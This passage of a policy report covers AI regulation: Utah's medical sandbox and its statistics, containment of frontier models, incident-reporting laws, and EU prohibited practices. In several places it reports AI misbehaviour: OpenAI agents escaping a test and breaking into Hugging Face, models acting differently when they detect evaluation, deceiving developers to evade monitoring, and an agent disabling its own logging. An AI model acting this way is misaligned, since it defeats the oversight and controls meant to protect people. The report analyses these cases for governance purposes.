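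The Doctronic trial also shows that officials can correct a sandbox while it is running. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the state to suspend the trial, which it had heard about only after the system was live. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It kept the trial going but set up a joint working group with the board. It has since removed two drugs from the list and tightened the test for reducing supervision. Doctronic now needs 250 renewals within each group of drugs to advance, instead of 250 in total.

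### What 500 patients can reveal

Suppose that 500 patients use the acne system and none suffers a serious adverse event. The true rate could still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in 500 is (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, about 0.6 percent, or 3 in 500. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which says that after *n* cases without an event, the upper 95 percent bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

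That bound is loose for a product that may reach many people. If 100,000 patients later used the system, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 600 serious events. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of at least one case among 500 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
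| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

The same arithmetic supports the change to the Doctronic trial. After 250 uneventful renewals across some 190 drugs, officials would have known almost nothing about any one drug. With 250 such renewals in each group of similar drugs, the bound for each group is about 1.2 percent, which is still high but at least applies to drugs that are alike.

The trial should therefore catch harms that are common, quick and confined to the patient. If the system often recommended too strong a cream, physicians would notice in the first stage, and patients would complain of irritation within days or weeks. The trial would probably miss rare or slow harms. Clindamycin, an antibiotic on the list, can encourage resistant bacteria over months of use, and these can spread to people who never used the app. The first two stages may last only twelve weeks in total, and a physician reviewing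 one patient's prescription would not see resistance building up across a population.

Checking only a sample makes some errors harder to find. A bad prescription that causes no complaint has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the monthly sample, so the system would have to make 29 of them before the physician had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. In May, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raised the related objection that staged trials make human review occasional instead of continuous. The state could reply that reviewing every case forever would remove much of the benefit, and that it is sensible to accept the risk for acne creams.

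The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the system stays the same. With software, both assumptions can fail at once. If the company updates the model, the earlier 500 cases are weaker evidence about the new version, and a faulty update could affect every patient on the same day.

### Could a sandbox test a frontier model?

No regulatory sandbox appears to have tested a frontier model for catastrophic risk. Officials have good reason to avoid such tests, and the Utah Office of AI Policy is less willing to test a product as the potential harm from a wrong answer becomes larger and harder to undo. Developers also have little reason to apply. Companies enter a sandbox because a rule blocks their product or they are unsure what the rule requires, and few laws stop anyone from building a more capable model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute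 test frontier models, but they offer no legal relief in return.

The EU may come closest. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can set up a sandbox for certain systems built on general-purpose models, mainly those where one company or group develops both the system and the model. These could include a large developer's own chatbot or agent. But the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the sandbox is optional and that small and medium-sized companies would have priority.

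A trial for catastrophic risk would also need a different kind of limit. Capping the number of patients protects the public in Utah because the total harm from acne prescriptions grows with the number of people who receive them. A single copy of a frontier model might be enough for a major cyberattack, so a cap on customers would offer little protection. The trial would have to contain the model itself in a computing environment cut off from other systems, which programmers also call a sandbox.

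Containment would have to begin before the developer used the model widely within the company, because the company's own network could be the first target. The model would need to work on simulated targets, without internet access or real passwords. For biological risks, evaluators could use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. The developer would have to protect the model's weights from theft, and the monitoring and shutdown controls would have to run on machines the model could not reach. Containment can fail even at a leading developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

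Repeating a contained test costs much less than recruiting patients, but the rule of three still applies. After 500 runs without an escape, the escape rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, and a widely used agent may carry out millions of tasks. The runs may also be unrepresentative if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Evaluators can learn more by deliberately trying to elicit a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, than by waiting for an accident. One success would show that the model has the ability, even if it would rarely use it, but repeated failure might only mean that the evaluators had not tried hard enough.

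## Incident reporting: what must be reported, and to whom

A company in a regulatory sandbox agrees to report what happens during its trial. Outside a sandbox, a developer must report only the events the law lists, and most laws list harms that have already occurred. Whether an authority learns about precursors to harm therefore depends heavily on the reporting threshold, which is how severe an event must be before the law requires a report. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have set thresholds for frontier models, and Japan's draft amendment would add another.

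### Where a report can get lost

Suppose an AI agent working on a customer's network switches off the software that records its actions. An engineer notices an hour later and switches the software back on before the agent has done any damage. Other companies can learn from this near miss only if it gets through six stages: detection, triage, the legal threshold for reporting, submission, analysis and warning.

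Developers detect incidents with automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). These tools miss many incidents. In a study the paper cites of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In the example, the customer's engineer saw the problem but the developer may not have, in which case the incident will go unreported unless the engineer tells someone.

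At triage, the developer's staff decide whether an alert reflects a real incident and how serious it is. A more sensitive monitor catches more incidents but also raises more false alarms, and tired staff may dismiss a real incident as another false alarm. The industry has no standard severity scale, so two developers could rate the same event differently.

The developer's lawyers then compare the event with the legal definition. They have some reason to read the definition narrowly, because a report may attract regulators and lawsuits. The EU has tried to weaken that incentive. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

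A company that decides to report an incident can still submit too little. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must report much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Signatories must also give customers and outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which would help the engineer in the example.

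The agency that receives the report has to work out what went wrong. Its staff may need records of the agent's actions, permissions and instructions, which the developer or customer may not have kept. If the agency lacks people who can read such records, the report may go unused.

Other developers may not receive a warning about an incident, even one that is well understood. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention other developers, who might learn of the event only from an anonymised annual summary.

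Small losses at each stage compound. If each of the six stages let through 80 percent of the events that reached it, only about 26 percent of events (0.8<sup>6</sup>) would end in a warning.

### The five sets of rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, while the code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. New York and Illinois use California's computing threshold to decide which models their laws cover.

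| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reportable events** | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same as California | Same as California |
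| **Near misses** | No | Generally no, though some security breaches count before anyone is hurt | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Deadline** | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
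| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect confidential information | Officials must protect confidential information | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
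| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| **What the recipient may order** | Corrective action, withdrawal or recall | Corrective measures and, in serious cases, withdrawal or recall | No stated power over the model | No stated power over the model | No stated power over the model |

Article 73 reports go to the national authorities that check products on the market, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so authorities may receive few of these reports before those dates.

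Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A breach can include the theft of a model's weights. Reporting such thefts is useful for reducing catastrophic risk because a thief might hold the weights for months before using them.

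The rules also differ in how certain a developer must be before it reports. Under the code, reasonable suspicion that a model caused the harm is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is still investigating could argue that the 15 days have not started. The gap between the states could therefore be wider than 12 days in practice.

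New York's final version, signed on 27 March 2026, also lets the new office write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file a statement naming three contacts, which should help officials reach the right person in an emergency. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer would not face this penalty for failing to report.

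Only Illinois requires outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors will check whether a large developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, the published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor may find that its detection or triage does not work, but the audit does not directly cover the separate duty to report incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required both audits and incident reports.

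### California's definition, part by part

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

| Event | Further condition | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | A theft that has not yet hurt anyone |
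| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | An attack that someone stops in time |
| A developer or user loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | An agent that escapes and injures nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception of a customer, or an escape without deception |

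One injured person is enough to meet the conditions about injury, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But if a criminal group steals a model that can help make a biological weapon, the theft becomes reportable under that heading only after someone is hurt.

The law is less clear about when harm from a catastrophic risk must be reported. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an unsupervised agent carried out a cyberattack that caused $200 million in damage, a developer could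 argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised, because the damage was below $1 billion. An official could reply that the law requires a report of "harm" from such a risk and sets no minimum for that harm. The first reading seems closer to the text, but the second would give the state much earlier notice.

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, so it is the only category that clearly covers precursors to harm. It applies only if the model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and the developer judges that the behaviour shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law gives no method for measuring that increase.

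The exclusion for evaluations makes sense because evaluators deliberately try to make models deceive them. Without it, developers that tested more thoroughly would have to file more reports, which could discourage testing. But evaluations are also where developers are most likely to discover deception before it does damage, so the exclusion keeps some of the earliest evidence out of the reporting system.

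The exclusion's limits are also uncertain. Suppose that evaluators test whether a model can break into a simulated network, and the model also hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software. The evaluators designed the test to elicit hacking, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not cover the deception. The developer might argue that a test of hacking naturally invites a model to evade monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a cybersecurity evaluation, raised this kind of question for California.

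Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could include some evidence from tests, such as deception that evaluators elicited. But developers decide what to assess, and they can choose a different reasonable schedule. In New York, the state's office must agree to a different schedule, which gives it slightly more control.

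### What the EU AI Office can do with a report

The EU AI Office gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duty to report had already applied to developers for a year, but until August the office could not fine them for breaching it.

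These powers address two weak points in the reporting process. If a report is too vague, the office can demand more detail, and a refusal can lead to a fine. If a report reveals a serious danger, the office can act under existing law, whereas the American state agencies might have to wait for new legislation. This could shorten the response lag considerably.

The office may not use its powers quickly, however. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with developers about whether their measures are adequate, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects these to continue. A developer has only days to report a serious incident, but the discussion that follows could take much longer. Developers also generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

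### What is known about reports and incidents so far

No government appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under these laws. In California, the public cannot obtain the reports, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised annual summary until 1 January 2027, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. The summaries may contain little detail, because few companies train models large enough to fall under these laws, and even an anonymised description could reveal which company was involved.

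A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that few incidents happened, that developers failed to notice them, or that the definition excluded them. Researchers would need an independent way to find incidents to tell these explanations apart.

Public databases offer a partial check. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms from public submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development finds cases in reputable news media, but counts only actual harms as incidents. Editors can group cases by cause or type of harm, and researchers can look for patterns that no single company would see.

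Such databases mostly contain events that became public. They are likely to miss an agent that misbehaves inside a developer's network, and a harm whose victims never learn that AI was involved. If journalists became more interested in AI, the number of recorded incidents could rise even if the true number stayed the same. Editors must also decide whether one fault that affects a thousand companies is one incident or a thousand, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved. The databases are therefore much better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often.

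Most governments have not built a stronger alternative. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. About a quarter, or roughly six countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds had such arrangements for identifying and monitoring signs of risk. Many governments therefore seem to monitor risks without giving companies a dependable way to report incidents.

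The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. It also combined incident reporting and near-miss sharing in one measure, so readers cannot tell how many countries do only one of them. Qiao and colleagues found that cooperation between countries was similarly weak. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

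### What aviation, nuclear power and medicine did differently

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for reporting harms from deployed AI, partly because existing regulators could use the reports to see where they already have the power to act. Other industries have run such systems for decades, with mixed results.

The United States created its confidential reporting system for aviation after a preventable crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

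Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety incidents to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system has collected more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, analysts cannot use the reports to calculate how often an error happens, but they can use them to find confusing charts or procedures before these cause deaths.

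Nuclear regulators estimate how close an event came to disaster. When a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977, operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor core.

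The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its accident precursor programme in 1979. Analysts enter the failures from an event that a plant has reported into a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If an event disabled one safeguard and left two others, which fail independently 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 50, the chance of core damage would be 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. The programme generally treats an event with a chance above 1 in a million as a precursor, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 or more as a significant precursor. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten into the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining in one place. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The corrosion had injured nobody, so a rule that required plants to report only injuries would not have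 covered it.

In medicine, reporting can be very incomplete even when doctors know what to look for. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. At that rate, each report would represent about 17 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so one report could represent from about 6 to 50 cases. A regulator therefore can't find the true total by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed number.

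AI lacks several of the conditions that make incident reporting useful in aviation. No neutral body collects confidential reports of ordinary mistakes from people throughout the AI industry, as NASA does for aviation. In Illinois, reports go to the Attorney General, who can also seek penalties from the company that filed them. California protects certain employees who disclose a substantial danger or a violation of the law, but it promises no comparable leniency to an engineer who reports their own minor error.

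AI also lacks an accepted account of how a small failure could grow into a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can list the safeguards between a stuck valve and a damaged core, and estimate how often each one fails. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a model that deceives its developer, partly because harm can occur in many ways and the model's abilities affect how well the safeguards work. Developers also replace their models within months, while a reactor may run for decades, so evidence about an AI system becomes outdated much faster.

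Governments could fix some of these problems without waiting for better science. They could let a neutral body receive near-miss reports, protect people who file them in good faith, and require developers to disclose how many tasks their agents perform, so that analysts could calculate incident rates. The main drawback would be the extra work. Sidhu and colleagues note that a broader reporting duty could burden both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read every report by hand. A duty limited to escapes, stolen weights and attempts to evade monitoring would produce far fewer reports than one covering every malfunction, and would still include many of the likely precursors of catastrophe.

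## Bans set in advance: the EU's list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, so an authority can often act before a product has hurt anybody, whereas an incident report reaches it only after something has gone wrong. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on the article, calls this a top-down approach to risk, because the legislators judged the danger instead of leaving others to judge it case by case. The list has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from August 2026. The bans protect people's rights against particular uses of AI, and none is aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

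### The eight original bans

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most face no special rules, some must meet disclosure or safety requirements, and Article 5 bans practices whose risk the legislators considered unacceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain the bans in more than 130 pages, most of which deal with the limits of each ban.

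| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same conditions |
| Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
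| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | Targeted searches for particular people remain legal |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
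| Identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats such as terrorism, and suspects of listed crimes, usually with prior authorisation |

Whether a ban applies can depend on small differences in the facts. If a shopping mall uses live facial recognition to find shoplifters for its own purposes, the last ban in the table does not cover it, though data protection law might. The mall would break the ban if it did the same on behalf of the police, because none of the exceptions covers shoplifting.

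According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the EU added a ban in 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

### What an authority must prove

Each ban has several conditions, and an authority must establish all of them. The ban on manipulation has four. A company must have put the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must be intended to lead, or actually lead, a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed choice. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

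A chatbot that imitates the voice of a man's daughter and persuades him to send it his savings seems to meet all four conditions. If a sales chatbot used a milder trick to sell him a slightly more expensive phone contract, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. The ban does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation, since a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or because manipulation earns a higher reward in training.

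The authority must therefore still make a case about harm for manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but for the other six practices it only has to prove that the practice occurred.

Both the company that supplies a system and the one that uses it can break a ban. An employer that uses a general-purpose model for a forbidden purpose is responsible even if the supplier's terms rule out that use. The European Commission expects suppliers to build in safeguards against misuse they could reasonably foresee, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Systems released under an open-source licence are not exempt from the bans.

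But the whole Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, people's purely personal use of AI, and research and testing before a system reaches the market. The last exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a city that wanted to try out facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival would have to comply with the Act or use one of its special testing schemes.

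The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission advises authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its advice is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the article in *Prohibited practices* as requiring a case-by-case assessment. A company whose product is close to one of these limits may have to wait years for a court to decide whether the product is banned, even though supporters of bans often value them for their certainty.

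### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on inferring workers' emotions was added after the Commission's original proposal of 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Act gives two main reasons for the ban: the science is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a weak position to object. Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk.

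A call centre that uses webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger is a clear case of a prohibited practice. An AI system is inferring an emotion from biometric data, the employees are at work, and the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety. The authority does not have to show that any employee lost a promotion or suffered from stress.

The same call centre may analyse its customers' voices, for example to help employees deal with angry callers. According to the European Commission, it may also analyse employees' voices to train them, provided that the results never reach the human resources department or affect their jobs. An inspector who found the software on the company's computers would need to learn whose voices it analysed and who saw the results.

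Systems that analyse messages are harder to classify under the AI Act than systems that analyse voices. On 14 May 2026, Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, about a plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams that analysed the emotional content of employees' messages to infer their stress levels. The warning cited the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and carried no fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws*.

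Under the guidelines, the emotion ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes how a person types but not the words they type. A plug-in that only read the text would probably escape the ban, while one that also measured keystroke rhythm would not. A company could not avoid the ban by describing the second version as a well-being tool, because the Commission does not accept general stress monitoring as a medical or safety use. Employees might find the two versions equally intrusive. The legislators wrote the ban around the technology they had in mind, and in this case the more general privacy law helped to cover the text-only version.

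### What the list leaves out

None of the bans depends on what a model can do. Training a model that can plan a biological attack, break into a power company's network or evade its developer's control does not in itself breach Article 5. The Act instead requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

This follows from the list's purpose. The legislators wanted to protect dignity, equality, privacy and other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so they banned practices that violate those rights by their nature. The Act is also mostly a product law, covering what companies sell and use in the EU, so it exempts research. That exemption is a considerable gap for catastrophic risk, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

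The European Commission's guidelines include an example close to a concern about loss of control, in which a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suppresses its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission treats this as a deceptive technique that the Act may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely. An authority could argue that the system had tricked an evaluator into approving it, but someone would first have to detect the behaviour that the system had learned to hide. The authority would also have to prove the remaining conditions, and the ban would apply only once the system was on the market or in use.

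The legislators also knew more about the practices they did ban, several of which were already familiar when they wrote the list. The guidelines' example of illegal scraping closely resembles the business of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that European regulators had been pursuing for years. Legislators write a ban like this after the first known case, to be in place before the next company's breach. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence are asking for a more difficult ban, on a technology that nobody has built yet.

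### Enforcement since February 2025

The bans became binding on 2 February 2025. The European Commission had expected enforcement to begin that August, and the Future of Privacy Forum gave the same date. The chapter on penalties did take effect then, but the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list, states that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans became binding. When the Commission published the review in May 2026, some member states had still not chosen their authorities. Some websites report fines under Article 5 before August 2026, but these reports conflict with the Commission's account.

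In the meantime, people affected by a banned practice could ask a national court for an injunction. This probably did little to help an employee who did not know that software was analysing their voice. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Since August 2026, national authorities and the EU AI Office have been able to enforce the bans. Denmark was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. In September 2026 its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry. Telemarketing is a sensible place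 to start, because the Commission's own example of illegal emotion recognition is a call centre. But an inspection does not establish that a company broke the law, and four months is a short time to investigate a case and decide on a fine.

Most countries divide supervision of the bans among several authorities. In Denmark one agency supervises five of the original bans and the data protection authority two, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. An Irish bill of February 2026 would give the central bank responsibility for financial services, the Workplace Relations Commission for employment, and the media and data protection regulators for other cases. These bodies know their industries, which should help them recognise a breach, but they may interpret the same ban differently. If a case affects several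 countries, the authority handling it must inform the others and the Commission, which can decide whether the practice is illegal.

### Two earlier orders and what they achieved

Authorities have a longer record of forbidding AI services under European privacy law. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a company to stop using personal data, which can amount to a ban on an AI service. These orders give some idea of how companies respond when told to stop, although they are not prohibition-first regulation, because they follow a suspected or proven breach by a particular company.

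At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. It objected that the company had given people too little information, had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age confirmation. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, and the company challenged the fine in court.

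The order was fast, and it changed the product. But the authority had named conditions that OpenAI could meet within weeks. A demand to prove that the model could never help with a cyberattack would have been much harder to meet. Many Italians also got round the block. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose in Italy after it began.

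Clearview AI responded differently. The company had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold searches of them, mainly to police forces. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it 20 million euros and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in their countries and to delete the data it already had on them. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers there. In 2023 the French authority added 5.2 million euros because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined the company another 30.5 million euros and put its database at more than 30 billion images, about three times the figure the Italian authority had given two years earlier. The Dutch authority also began to consider whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

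The obvious difference is that OpenAI wanted Italian customers, while Clearview had no European business to lose. Article 5 now bans Clearview's method of building a database, with a higher maximum fine than the GDPR's 4 percent of turnover, but a higher fine adds little if the authority cannot collect it. A ban on dangerous frontier models would presumably work well against developers that depend on European sales but badly against others.

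A ban can also work without orders or fines if companies drop a product because of it, but it is hard to show that the ban was the reason. HireVue, a maker of recruitment software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews, and in June 2022 Microsoft said that it would withdraw tools that inferred emotions from faces. Both decisions came well before the EU adopted its ban on emotion recognition, and after researchers and campaigners had criticised the technology. A company that left the market in 2025 might have been responding to the same criticism. Comparing what the same suppliers offer employers inside and outside the EU would be a more convincing test.

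### How the Commission reviewed the list

The Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list needs to change. In its first review, of May 2026, the Commission set two tests for a new ban, and a practice must meet both. It must be a new or emerging practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and isn't covered by the existing bans, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

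The Commission asked member states, companies and the public for their views. It received 547 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2025, and just over a tenth proposed additional bans. It took the rest, including those that had not answered the question, as satisfied with the list. Most member states that took part in the discussions also saw no need for changes, mainly because they had almost no practical experience with the bans.

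The Commission also searched the OECD's incident database, which contained 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 percent deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of these, about 750, involved a banned practice or one that might warrant a ban. The EU thus reviewed its prohibitions using the same kind of monitoring data that a monitoring-first regulator would use.

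The clearest gap was sexual deepfakes, which the ban on manipulation did not cover because the systems that make them do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament had already proposed a ban months before the review's warning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The European Commission wanted more evidence for other proposed bans. When some respondents asked it to ban emotion recognition in migration control, it saw no immediate need, because there was no evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules had not yet taken effect, so nobody could have collected such evidence. New practices are therefore allowed by default, and anyone who wants one banned has to show that the existing rules are not enough.

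One member state suggested a ban more directly relevant to catastrophic risk, on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that existing laws on cybersecurity and computer attacks were probably sufficient, but agreed to monitor the issue. Those laws punish attackers, though a ban could also have stopped a company from selling them the tool. However, it would have missed most frontier models, because their developers intend them for general use, even if the models are very good at breaking into computers.

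The review's method is also poorly suited to finding precursors of catastrophe. The Commission excluded incidents that posed only hypothetical risks and considered damage that had occurred or been reasonably likely. It might therefore have excluded an agent that escaped from a test and did no harm, even if a journalist had heard about it. The newest incidents were also almost a year old when the review appeared. The Commission can itself add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, within certain limits, but to add a ban it has to propose new legislation and get the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

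## Bans that take effect when a danger threshold is crossed

A threshold ban depends on what a model can do, unlike the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Developers are free to build and sell models until one reaches a stated level of danger, and then they must stop or add safeguards before continuing. This is monitoring-first regulation until a model crosses the threshold, since somebody has to keep testing the models, and then a prohibition written before anyone was hurt takes effect. People who expect dangerous abilities within a year and people who never expect them can accept the same rule, because it requires little more than testing if those abilities never appear.

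### One ban in five parts

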